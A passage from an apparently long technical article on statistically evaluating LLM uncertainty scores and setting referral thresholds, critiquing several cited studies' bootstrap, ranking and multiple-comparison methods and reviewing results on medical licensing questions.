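Neither method can make up for a very small class. With five right answers, each redrawn set contains on average only about three different ones, and the interval can reflect only the variety among those five. If a score ranks all five below every wrong answer, every redrawn AUROC is 1 and the interval has zero width. As a planning guide, if the two AUROCs have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.8, a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 1.8 times the standard error of one AUROC. With 200 answers in total, that gap is about 0.13 if five are right, 0.09 if 12 are right, and 0.06 if 100 are right.

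### What to resample

A bootstrap measures only the random variation in what it resamples. Resampling questions captures the variation from the choice of questions and most of the randomness in sampled answers, because each question has its own random samples. It doesn't capture anything that affects all the answers at once.

| Source of variation | Covered by redrawing questions? | How to measure it |
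|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Yes | Paired bootstrap |
| Random sampling of answers | Yes, together with the questions | Generate new samples for the same questions to see its share |
| Choice of judge | No | Relabel with other judges |
| Random seed in training a probe | No | Retrain with several seeds |
| Prompt, model version and settings | No | Run the whole test again |

The judge alone can give an AUROC a standard deviation of up to 0.04, as the section on labelling described. Training also depends on a seed, which sets random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. If a trained score beats a baseline with one seed and loses with the next, testing the first seed on more questions won't show that the method is better.

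A repeated run in *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) suggests how large such shared changes can be. The study tested 13 scores on seven datasets and four models, and included a second set of answers from one model, GPT-4.1-mini. On 171 summaries of financial texts, the AUROC of a score called CoCoA was 0.511 in the first run, with an interval of 0.42 to 0.60, and 0.327 in the second. Random sampling alone is unlikely to produce a shift that large. A change that affected many answers, perhaps in the configuration or the labels, probably contributed, and the interval from the first run does not account for such changes.

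Researchers can also resample the wrong thing. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, tested six scores on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 50 questions from each of three datasets. In three of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model got every question right, which leaves the AUROC undefined. For each pair of scores, Cherif calculated the difference in AUROC for each of the other nine combinations, then bootstrapped those nine differences. Four of the eight comparisons reported came out significant.

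Redrawing cells tests whether a lead would hold up in a new collection of models and datasets. But the method treats the nine cells as independent draws from a larger population, when they come from only three datasets and all four models answered the same questions. It also doesn't account for how precisely each AUROC is known. On TruthfulQA, which produced the highest AUROC of any cell (0.915), the models gave 186 wrong answers and only 14 right ones, an average of 3.5 right answers per cell. Cherif says the 93% error rate provides ample cases for robust discrimination, but precision depends on the rarer class, so such a high error rate makes the estimates less precise.

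The school science questions had the reverse problem, with only five wrong answers out of 200. Self-consistency, which measures agreement among five samples, had an AUROC of 0.932, with a bootstrap interval of 0.883 to 0.976. The standard-error formula gives a range about three times as wide. All five wrong answers came from SmolLM2, and within its own answers the AUROC was 0.778. The higher figure mostly reflects comparisons between SmolLM2's errors and the other three models' right answers.

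The top-scoring method in *HalluScan* depends on how the answers are combined. Self-evaluation, in which a model rates the claims in its own answer, led self-consistency by 0.688 to 0.638 when Cherif pooled all 600 answers. Averaging the nine cells instead put self-consistency ahead by 0.686 to 0.627, though the interval for this difference included zero. Pooling mixes datasets with error rates of 2.5%, 74% and 93%, which favors scores that differ between datasets.

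### An inversion that could be chance

Mittal and Mittal reported that the ranking of four scores "actively inverts" between two small models that could run on a phone or laptop. Each model answered 200 TriviaQA questions. Llama-3.2-3B got 12 right and Qwen2.5-3B got 5. The table gives each AUROC with its bootstrap interval:

| Score | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Token margin (from token probabilities) | 0.718 (0.573–0.838) | 0.887 (0.815–0.946) |
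| Word overlap between samples | 0.836 (0.746–0.908) | 0.873 (0.767–0.965) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499–0.859) | 0.892 (0.798–0.964) |
| SelfCheckGPT (share of samples that contradict the answer) | 0.723 (0.543–0.883) | 0.856 (0.720–0.960) |

To compare the two rankings, Mittal and Mittal used Spearman's correlation:

$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{k(k^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a score's two ranks and $k$ is the number of scores. In the order of the table, the ranks are 3, 1, 4, 2 for Llama and 2, 3, 1, 4 for Qwen. The squared differences add up to 18, so the correlation is 1 − 108/60 = −0.80.

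A correlation of −0.80 between two rankings of four items could easily be chance, because four items can be arranged in only 24 orders. One is the exact reverse of the Llama ranking, with a correlation of −1, and three others have a correlation of −0.80. If the Qwen ranking were completely random, a correlation of −0.80 or lower would occur one time in six (4 of 24). A correlation at least this far from zero in either direction would occur one time in three.

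The ranks could also change easily. On Llama, SelfCheckGPT leads token margin by 0.005, and swapping them would make the correlation −0.40. On Qwen, semantic entropy leads token margin by 0.005, and swapping both pairs would make the correlation zero. All four scores on Qwen lie within 0.036 of each other, and a single right answer could close that gap by moving past 35 of the 195 wrong answers.

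The data therefore leave the ranking unsettled. They don't show that it reverses, since both models could have the same true ranking. Mittal and Mittal also conclude that rankings from larger models don't carry over to small ones, but the correlation can't support that because it compares two small models. Their advice to test scores again on the model one plans to use is still sensible, partly because the intervals are so wide.

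The same study treats word overlap and semantic entropy as tied because their intervals overlap. On Llama, the gap between them is 0.145, and the intervals imply standard errors of about 0.04 and 0.09. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the gap is 1.8 times its standard error, just short of significance. If the correlation is 0.8, the ratio is 2.3, which would be significant. A paired test on the per-question scores, which Mittal and Mittal say they released, would show within seconds whether the gap is significant.

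### A winner that changed with the folds

Labelled answers are scarce, so someone testing a trained score needs to use them for both training and testing. Pawar and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the questions into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set. The tester can then compute an AUROC for each fold and average the five, or pool the test results and compute one AUROC.

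For GPT-4.1-mini, averaging over folds and pooling put the same family of scores first on six of the seven datasets. The exception was a set of 30 multi-part questions about regulatory filings. Averaging put a score called Gated first, with 0.731 against 0.683 for CoCoA, while pooling put CoCoA first, with 0.728 against 0.688 for Gated.

Pooling compares wrong and right answers across all folds, while the within-fold method compares only those in the same fold. Each fold has six questions, and a fold with three wrong and three right answers has only nine pairs, so reordering one pair changes that fold's AUROC by 0.11. The published figures are consistent with a split of 14 and 16 answers, which would make 224 pairs when pooled but only about 45 within folds. CoCoA's pooled lead would then come to nine pairs out of 224. The interval for CoCoA's AUROC ran from 0.53 to 0.92. With trained scores,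 pooling may also compare outputs on different scales, because each fold has its own classifier. Either method is defensible if the researcher chooses it in advance, but a lead that depends on the choice isn't worth reporting as a win.

Pawar and colleagues also report that the leading score's interval overlapped at least one rival's on every dataset, and they conclude that their results don't establish a best score on any of them. This is clearly right for questions about finance and law, where their Stacked score had 0.746 and TopK had 0.735, a gap of about half a standard error even with a correlation of 0.8. On reading handwritten cheques, though, Stacked had 0.749 and the best score from any other family had 0.626. With a correlation of 0.5, that gap would be 2.7 standard errors, so the difference may be real even though the intervals overlap.

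### Counting the comparisons

A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. Thirteen scores form 13 × 12 / 2 = 78 pairs, so comparing every pair on seven datasets takes 546 tests. If all the scores were equally good, about 27 of those tests would still show a significant difference. A researcher who looks over the table and tests only the largest gaps has in effect made all 546 comparisons.

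The study by Pawar and colleagues also includes 84 simpler tests of whether a score separates wrong answers from right ones at all. Each produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the score were useless. Of the 84 p-values, 37 are below 0.05, where we would expect about four if every score were useless. The simplest adjustment for running many tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives a limit of 0.0006. Between 15 and 17 results meet it; the exact number is unclear because two p-values are reported only as "below 0.001". Most of the others may be genuine, but nobody can tell which. Four of the 37 come from versions of semantic entropy that did significantly *worse* than chance on one dataset, so a small p-value alone doesn't mean that a score is useful. Pawar and colleagues describe the tests as unadjusted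 and exploratory.

Holm's method is less strict than Bonferroni's and gives the same protection. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with $0.05/m$, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The best protection is to name one comparison before running the test, such as the new score against the strongest baseline on the pooled cells, and to use the other comparisons only as ideas for the next test.

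Corrections for significance don't stop the winner's lead from being overestimated. If 13 scores are equally good, and their measured AUROCs have standard errors of 0.04 and correlations of 0.8, the highest measured AUROC will exceed the true value by 0.03 on average, according to the formula in the section on baselines. Finding out how much of a lead was luck requires testing the scores on new questions.

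Counts of first places have a similar problem. Across the 26 combinations of model and dataset for which Pawar and colleagues could compute an AUROC, the Stacked family came first 11 times, CoCoA seven, TopK five, Gated three, and semantic entropy and its relatives once. One tie between Stacked and CoCoA counts for both. The comparison included three versions of Stacked but only one of TopK, so Stacked had more chances to come first.

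### Combining cells into one ranking

Most papers reduce a large table to one ranking, and the method of combining the cells can decide the winner. These are four of the scores that Pawar and colleagues tested, with one version of each and the pooled AUROCs for GPT-4.1-mini on all seven datasets:

| Score | Mean AUROC | Mean rank among the four | Head-to-head wins out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked (classifier using token probabilities and agreement in meaning) | 0.647 | 2.57 | 10 |
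| Gated (semantic entropy, or a classifier when all samples agree) | 0.640 | 2.71 | 9 |
| CoCoA (improbability of the answer times its distance from the samples) | 0.637 | 2.29 | 12 |
| TopK (token entropy plus variation between samples) | 0.628 | 2.43 | 11 |

Stacked has the highest mean AUROC because it wins by wide margins on two datasets. CoCoA has the best mean rank and the most wins. Each of these figures summarizes only seven noisy AUROCs, so the leads are weak evidence that either method is better.

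Mean AUROC doesn't show how much results vary across datasets. A large gap on one dataset can outweigh small losses on several others, and an AUROC based on five wrong answers counts as much as one based on 500. The mean also leaves out cells where AUROC is undefined.

Mean rank and win rate don't reflect the size of each lead. TopK beats Gated by 0.002 on one dataset and Stacked beats TopK by 0.299 on another, but each counts as one win. When every score appears in every cell and there are no ties, mean rank and overall win rate give the same order. Both also depend on which other scores are in the table. Without TopK, the other three scores would have seven wins each, so CoCoA's lead comes entirely from beating TopK on five of the seven datasets.

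McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, tried to build uncertainty into the win rate. They compared 11 scores on five models and four datasets. Counting an AUROC higher by 0.001 as a full win exaggerates small differences, so they drew each AUROC at random from a normal distribution based on its DeLong interval, and played 100 simulated matches between each pair of scores in each cell. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each score a strength $\pi$ such that

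$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

and computed a 95% interval for each score's rank. Three scores could plausibly be first. Two of them estimate how many distinct meanings the model would produce, including some that the samples missed, and their intervals were ranks 1 to 3 and 1 to 4. Kernel language entropy, a more complicated measure of how similar the samples are, also had 1 to 3. Standard semantic entropy was somewhere between 7 and 11, along with four other scores.

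A range of ranks shows uncertainty much better than a single list, but these ranges may be too narrow. Bradley–Terry intervals shrink as the number of matches grows, and the simulated matches all come from the same 20 or so cells. Playing 1,000 matches per cell instead of 100 would therefore narrow the intervals without adding any information about the scores. McCabe and colleagues also drew the AUROCs of two competing scores separately, though both came from the same answers. This error works in the other direction, because ignoring the pairing makes real differences look more like chance.

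Ielanskyi and colleagues used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare people who may never have met. Every score starts at 1,000 points. The program picks a cell and two scores at random, and the one with the higher AUROC wins. The expected result for score $i$ and its new rating are

$$E_i = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}, \qquad R_i \leftarrow R_i + K(S_i - E_i)$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the current ratings, $S_i$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ is the step size, which they set to 2. A win between equals therefore moves one point from the loser to the winner. A score that leads by 400 points should win ten matches for each one it loses, so another win earns it only 0.18 points, while a defeat costs it 1.82. They ran 100,000 matches and averaged the last 1,000 ratings.

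Elo still works when some scores are missing from some cells of the table, whereas mean ranks become hard to compare. It also makes it easy to rate scores separately by task. In the ratings of Ielanskyi and colleagues, correcting for length hurt almost everywhere, though it helped in detecting whether someone had scrambled the words of a source text. Giving more weight to tokens that matter for the meaning hurt in most settings. P(True) didn't excel at any task. G-NLL and Eigenscore did well on code. With models that had no instruction tuning, every score did so badly that a random control earned a high rating.

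These findings are useful because they concern groups of scores and kinds of task, where many cells show the same result. A small gap between two ratings is much weaker evidence. Elo, like a win rate, leaves out the margin of each win, and the variation over the last 1,000 matches reflects the step size more than the number of cells. The overall rating also depends on how many models the researchers ran on each task. Of 26 cells with correctness labels, nine came from COLLIE, the test of writing text to fit constraints, and two from TriviaQA.

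Elo and Bradley–Terry also assume that each score has a single strength, which may not hold in real results. In the GPT-4.1-mini data, Stacked beats CoCoA on four of seven datasets, CoCoA beats TopK on five, and TopK beats Stacked on four. No set of strengths can reproduce this cycle. The scores do well on different datasets, and a single ranking doesn't show that.

All of these methods become overconfident when they treat cells as independent. Four models tested on one dataset face the same questions, the same faults in the answer key and usually the same judge, so a score that gets lucky with one model will tend to get lucky with all four. If the lead of one score over another has a correlation of $r$ between cells, then $m$ cells are worth only

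$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, four models on the same dataset count as 1.6 cells. Seven datasets with four models each would look like 28 results and carry the weight of about 11. Cells that share a model are related as well, since a model that rarely varies its answers will hold back every sampling score on every dataset.

The paired bootstrap can account for the shared questions if the tester applies it to the whole table at once. The tester draws questions at random within each dataset and uses the same draw for every model and score. The tester then recomputes every AUROC, along with the mean, win rate or rating that the paper reports. After a few thousand repeats, the spread shows how much that reported figure depends on the choice of questions. To claim that a score would also lead on new datasets, the tester would have to resample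 whole datasets, and three or even seven datasets are too few for a reliable interval. A rough substitute is to leave out one dataset at a time and see whether the winner changes.

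## Setting a threshold where errors are costly

Even the best uncertainty score only ranks answers, so someone has to pick a threshold. The system then releases the answers that score below the threshold and withholds the others or refers them to a person.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and its uncertainty score has an AUROC of 0.85. Suppose also that the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution with the same spread. The averages of the two groups are then

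$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.85) = 1.47$$

standard deviations apart, where $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the point on a standard normal curve below which a given share of values lies. To catch 45 of the 50 errors, the threshold has to be 1.28 standard deviations below the average wrong answer, which is only 0.18 above the average right answer. About 43% of right answers score higher than that. The system therefore refers 45 wrong answers and 406 right ones, and 5 of the 549 answers it releases are wrong, or 0.9%. Other thresholds give these results:

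| Errors caught | Answers referred | Answers released | Error rate among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 5.0% |
| 25 | 93 | 907 | 2.8% |
| 40 | 293 | 707 | 1.4% |
| 45 | 451 | 549 | 0.9% |
| 49 | 735 | 265 | 0.4% |

Catching the first 25 errors takes 93 referrals, but going from 40 to 49 takes another 442. With an AUROC of 0.95, catching 45 errors would take about 186 referrals instead of 451.

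### How costs fix the threshold

Let $c_E$ be the cost of releasing a wrong answer and $c_R$ the cost of referring any answer. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being wrong, releasing it costs $p\,c_E$ on average. Referral is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{c_R}{c_E}$$

This assumes that reviewers correct every error they see. If they correct only a share $r$, the limit rises to $c_R/(r\,c_E)$, because each referral prevents less harm. In the example above, 14 errors would get through instead of 5 if reviewers corrected 80% of the errors they saw.

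The table applies the simpler rule to the same 1,000 answers, with costs measured in referrals:

| Cost of one error | Refer if the chance of error exceeds | Answers referred | Errors released | Total cost | Cost of referring nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 53 | 31 | 210 | 250 |
| 20 | 5% | 259 | 12 | 490 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1% | 669 | 2 | 826 | 5,000 |

Referring everything would cost 1,000 in each case. The score is most useful in the middle row, where it halves the cost of either releasing everything or referring everything. It helps less when the cost of an error is very low or very high, because releasing nearly everything or referring nearly everything, respectively, is already close to the best policy.

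Few organisations can say what a wrong answer costs them, but a manager can assess a threshold without putting a price on errors or referrals, by judging whether preventing one more error is worth the extra referrals. At the threshold that catches 45 errors, borderline answers have a 2.3% chance of being wrong, so preventing one more error takes about 43 more referrals.

With enough labelled answers, a tester can try each possible threshold, add up $c_R$ for every answer referred and $c_E$ for every error released, and keep the threshold with the lowest total cost. This doesn't require normal distributions or calibrated probabilities. Many researchers instead maximise Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Youden's J weights the two rates equally, which gives the lowest total cost only when one error costs as much as 1/(error rate) referrals, or 20 referrals in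 the example.

### Choosing a threshold on separate data

The tester should choose the threshold on one set of labelled answers, the calibration set, and measure its performance on another.

A calibration set can give a guarantee about the share of errors caught. Suppose it contains $n_w$ wrong answers, and the system refers every new answer that scores at least as high as the $k$-th lowest of them. If the new wrong answers come from the same source as the old ones and there are no ties, then

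$$P(\text{a new wrong answer is released}) = \frac{k}{n_w+1}$$

because the new answer is equally likely to take any place in the order. With 50 wrong answers and $k$ = 5, the probability is 5/51, or 9.8%. This is a simple case of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out examples to control how often a rule fails.

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn. A single set of 50 wrong answers could easily produce a threshold that releases 3% of errors, or one that releases 19%. That range narrows only if the calibration set contains more wrong answers.

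A guarantee about the error rate among released answers needs a different check. The tester fixes the threshold, applies it to fresh answers, and counts the errors among those released. If 300 released answers contain no errors, the true rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Five errors among 549 released answers, as in the example, only show that the rate is below about 1.9%. Both guarantees fail if the questions the model receives in use differ from those in the calibration set.

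### When the questions or the prompt change

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, measured how much a change of questions matters. They set thresholds for 19 scores using 500 questions, applied them to 1,000 TriviaQA questions, and compared the share of errors caught with the share they had aimed for. They repeated this for every target from 0 to 100% and averaged the gaps. These are the averages for five of the scores, in percentage points:

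| Score | Llama-3-8B: threshold from TriviaQA | From Natural Questions | From GSM8K (mathematics) | GPT-4o-mini: threshold from TriviaQA | From Natural Questions | From GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Perplexity (as average log-probability) | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| P(True) | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 | 12.3 | 16.3 | 20.0 |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 | 8.4 | 13.1 | 14.2 |
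| Probe | 4.6 | 2.9 | 14.2 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Most thresholds for Llama worked well when they were set on matching questions. When they were set on mathematics problems, P(True) missed its target by a quarter of all errors on average. Stated confidence did badly even with matching questions, probably because the model used only a few round numbers, which left few thresholds to choose from.

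For GPT-4o-mini, however, thresholds from Natural Questions did better than thresholds from TriviaQA itself on 10 of the 16 scores tested. This is probably because GPT-4o-mini makes few mistakes on TriviaQA, so 500 questions contain too few wrong answers to place the threshold precisely. A larger set of slightly different questions may therefore be better than a small set of matching ones.

The gaps don't show whether a threshold caught too many errors or too few. Even if a threshold keeps catching the same share of errors, the error rate among released answers can change. If the share of wrong answers doubles, a threshold that still catches 90% of them releases about twice as many wrong answers as before.

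Bakman and colleagues also altered the prompts. Adding typing errors or three earlier exchanges barely changed how well most scores ranked the answers. Telling the models to sound confident worsened the rankings more, especially for scores based on GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. Scores that compare samples were less affected. The prompt for Llama included the words "Avoid hesitation or uncertainty", and an automated search found a similar prompt for GPT-4o-mini. An operator might well add a similar line to a system's instructions to make its answers sound more professional.

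These prompt tests used the prediction rejection ratio, which depends only on how the scores rank the answers. A prompt could lower every uncertainty score by the same amount without changing this ratio, but a fixed threshold would then let through many more wrong answers. Anyone who edits a prompt should therefore recheck the threshold, even if the ranking is known to be robust.

### Meeting a target error rate

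Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a system can keep to a stated error rate in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. For target error rates from 5% to 30%, they picked the threshold that released the most answers while keeping the error rate in a calibration set at or below the target. They then measured the error rate on test questions.

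With semantic entropy, the actual error rate missed the target by an average of 8 percentage points on TriviaQA, 11 on biomedical questions and 41 on a harder set of medical questions. The last figure is inflated by how the study scored cases where no threshold met the target. This happened often on the harder medical questions because the models answered only 17% to 23% of them correctly. In those cases the system released no answers, and therefore no errors, but the study counted the model's overall error rate as the result.

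Part of the remaining gap arises because each calibration set had only 150 questions. Choosing the loosest threshold that just meets the target also favours thresholds that met it by chance. Phillips and colleagues do not claim a conformal guarantee.

But some of the failures would persist with any amount of data. Semantic entropy gives many answers a score of exactly zero, and some of these are confident errors. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers score zero and 40 of those are wrong. Even the strictest threshold must release all 400 or none, so the system can't get its error rate below 10% without withholding every answer. For Ministral 8B on the biomedical questions, no threshold on any of the three entropy-based scores could bring the error rate down to 15% while still letting the model answer a useful share of questions.

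Phillips and colleagues propose combining each entropy score with a probe, which can separate answers that tie at zero. For Ministral, this lowered the floor. They report that the combination generally improves both the ranking and the match with the target. Their detailed results support this for sequence probability (averaged over tokens), where the match improved in 8 of 12 model-dataset pairs. For semantic entropy, the strongest of the entropy scores, the match improved in only 5 of 12. On the biomedical questions, adding the probe increased Qwen's average miss from 20 points to 39. Combining scores is worth trying, but the combined score needs the same test as any other.

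### Training a model for selective answering

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, change the model instead of the score. They use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. The model answers and states its confidence, and the training program ranks the $N$ answers in a batch from least to most confident. The answer at rank $r$ gets a reward of

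$$\pm\sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{1}{N-j+1}$$

with a plus sign if it is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. In a batch of five, the least confident answer gains or loses 0.2 and the most confident one 2.28. A confident error therefore costs more than eleven times as much as a hesitant one. The weights come from the area under the risk-coverage curve.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on questions that require combining facts from several texts. On held-out questions of that kind, the most confident 10% of its answers were right 66% of the time, compared with 54% for a model rewarded for both calibration and correctness, and 46% for one rewarded for correctness alone. The model rewarded for calibration was much better calibrated, with an average error of 0.05 against 0.24, so good calibration did not guarantee good ranking.

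They then simulated a medical deployment with questions from MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions. None of the models had trained on such questions, and they answered 57% to 59% correctly. The researchers chose thresholds on 1,272 questions to reach 75% accuracy, and applied them to 1,273 others:

| Training | Questions answered | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No threshold reached 75% | – |
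| Correctness and calibration | 1.4% | 72.2% |
| Selective answering | 3.0% | 78.9% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that only their method met the target with reasonable coverage. The percentages come from 13 right answers out of 18 for the calibrated model and 30 out of 38 for the new method. With one more of its 18 answers right, the calibrated model would have reached 78%, above the target, and the 95% interval for the new method runs from about 64% to 89%. The test therefore can't distinguish the two methods. The new method's threshold was also a stated confidence of 100%, so an operator who wanted fewer errors couldn't have set a stricter one.

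A system that refers 97% of questions and gets a fifth of the rest wrong would be no use in a clinic. As Luo and colleagues acknowledge, whether answering so few questions is acceptable depends on the consequences of errors and referrals, and a stronger model would answer more. The evidence for the training method comes mainly from the larger ranking tests.

### Evidence from medical exam questions

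Stated confidence is the easiest score to show a doctor, but on exam questions it has often barely separated right answers from wrong ones. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 licensing questions from five specialties, each in three wordings. Average confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. GPT-4o had one of the largest gaps, 64.4% against 59.0%. If the reported standard deviations (16 and 14 points) describe individual answers and the scores are roughly normally distributed, that gap corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.60.

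Token probabilities did much better on the US licensing questions that Bentegeac and colleagues used. Their AUROC ranged from 0.71 for the small Phi-3-Mini to 0.87 for GPT-4o, while that of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 to 0.70. A threshold on GPT-4o's token probability would refer about 28% of its answers, catch 87% of its errors, and cut the error rate among released answers from 11% to 2%.

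That is the most encouraging clinical result for a simple score, but it is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold on the same questions they used to evaluate it. They chose it using Youden's J, which at an error rate of 11% amounts to assuming that an error is about nine times as bad as a referral. That seems low for medicine. The results also depended on the exam. On questions from mainland China, the AUROC of token probability fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8B.

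More recent models state their confidence more accurately, though not equally well in every specialty. In the study from the Charité hospital in Berlin, Boie and colleagues tested six models on 100 questions from each of 20 specialties. The calibration error, averaged over the models, ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident.

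Some of that threefold difference is noise, because 100 questions per specialty would produce a calibration error of a few points even for a perfectly calibrated model. Picking the best and worst of 20 specialties also exaggerates the difference. The overconfidence in preventive medicine is too large to dismiss as noise, though ambiguous questions could be the cause as easily as the models. The study also incorrectly treats a calibration error of 0.10 as meaning that at least one decision in ten is confidently wrong. A model that always states 70% confidence and is right 80% of the time has the same calibration error, but it is underconfident.

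*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) tested both calibration and discrimination in ten open models, using 1,810 questions from 11 specialties, sorted into six types such as diagnosis and treatment. Semantic entropy, computed from the options chosen in ten sampled answers, did best overall. G-NLL, which uses the probability of the single greedy answer, did poorly. For DeepSeek-R1-70B on six common specialties, the AUROC was 0.84 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for G-NLL.

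The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the best discrimination, but it answered only about half of the questions in those specialties correctly and was among the worst calibrated. As the section on measurement explained, weak models make many errors that are easy to detect, so a high AUROC is no reason to choose a weak model. Results also differed by question type. OpenBioLLM-70B, a model tuned on medical text, was the most accurate on questions about procedures but had the worst uncertainty scores of any model on them. High accuracy on a type of question is therefore weak evidence that a threshold will work on it.

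Testoni and Calixto also tried a form of conformal prediction that returns a set of options, which should contain the right one 90% of the time. Over six specialties with 145 questions each, the sets contained the right option 93.8% of the time for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 90.1% for OpenBioLLM-70B, but only 85.5% for Llama-3.1-70B, which fell short of 90% in every specialty. Chance is very unlikely to explain that shortfall over 870 questions. Confident errors may be the cause, because the sets came from sampled answers, and a model that repeats one wrong option never samples the right one. OpenBioLLM's 86.2% on infectious diseases could be due to chance, since that specialty had only 145 questions.

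### Why one threshold can fail some patients

A threshold can meet its target overall but miss it for a particular group. Suppose 45 of the 50 errors in the first example concern one group of patients and 5 concern a smaller group. If the system catches 42 of the 45 and 3 of the 5, it catches 90% of all errors but only 60% of those affecting the smaller group.

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, found signs that this could happen. They took 2,364 US licensing questions about adult patients and added one sentence giving the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both. The sentence was not meant to change the right answer. They measured accuracy, along with confidence based on semantic entropy, for nine models:

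| Model | Original accuracy | Change with "heterosexual" | Change with "homosexual" | Change in confidence with "homosexual" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.4% | −2.7 | −7.2 | −5.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.4% | −1.4 | −3.1 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.3% | −1.7 | −2.9 | −2.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | −0.8 | −1.4 | −1.3 |

Changes are in percentage points. Accuracy fell in all nine models when the sentence said "homosexual", though in some only slightly. Part of the drop comes from adding any sentence, so the fair comparison is with the same sentence saying "heterosexual". Sentences about religion had smaller and less consistent effects. Mentioning both religion and sexual orientation sometimes lowered accuracy more than mentioning either alone, but for OpenBioLLM "homosexual" alone lowered it the most.

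GPT-4.1-mini's result matters most for a referral rule because the model made about 14% more errors while its average confidence hardly changed. A fixed threshold would probably let many of those extra errors through. In a version without answer options, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 3.8 points with "homosexual" and 0.6 with "heterosexual". In one case, the model switched from a correct diagnosis of liver-related kidney failure to an HIV-related kidney disease that nothing in the description supported, and its confidence stayed high.

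Testoni and Calixto call this a "calibration crisis", which is stronger than their main measure supports. That measure, the Brier score, also gets worse when accuracy falls, and for GPT-5.1 it rose by only 6% from a low 0.07. A direct test would be to set a threshold on the original questions and count the wrong answers released in each version.

Removing such details from the prompt isn't a reliable fix, since they can be medically relevant and a model may infer them anyway. A tester should instead report the share of errors caught, the share of answers referred and the error rate among released answers for each group. Estimating a 90% catch rate to within 6 percentage points requires about 100 errors per group, or 2,000 answers per group if 5% are wrong. Changing one sentence in existing questions is a first check that needs less data, because each question serves as its own comparison.

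### A model's own refusal to guess

Many models decline some questions without any external score. Refusal also trades coverage for fewer errors, but the developer sets the trade-off. An operator can usually adjust it only indirectly, through prompts or settings.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this behaviour with a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct:

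$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

As of December 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rates in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), both 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was next with 8%. The even smaller MiniCPM5-1B was first on an earlier version of the list, with 1%. A model can get a low rate by declining to answer almost every question, so the rate doesn't measure knowledge.

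The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it got about 12% wrong. That implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57%, but only about 13% of the answers it gave were wrong. A hypothetical model that answers 20% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 8% would get 6.4% of all questions wrong, which is 24% of those it answers. Its answers would be less reliable despite its much lower hallucination rate.

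Refusal behaviour can change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. Such a change also alters which answers get an uncertainty score. If the new version declines the questions on which the old one's answers scored as highly uncertain, the remaining errors will be harder to detect, and the old threshold will no longer be suitable. An operator should recalibrate after every model update and count refusals as referrals.

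### What exam questions leave out

All of these clinical studies used exam questions. An exam question supplies the relevant facts, leaves out most irrelevant ones, and has one agreed answer. A real patient's record may be incomplete or contradictory, and the doctor may ask the wrong question. Exam scoring also treats all errors equally, even though a wrong drug dose can be fatal, unlike a wrong date of discovery. These data can't be used to set a threshold based on harm because they don't record how harmful each error would be.

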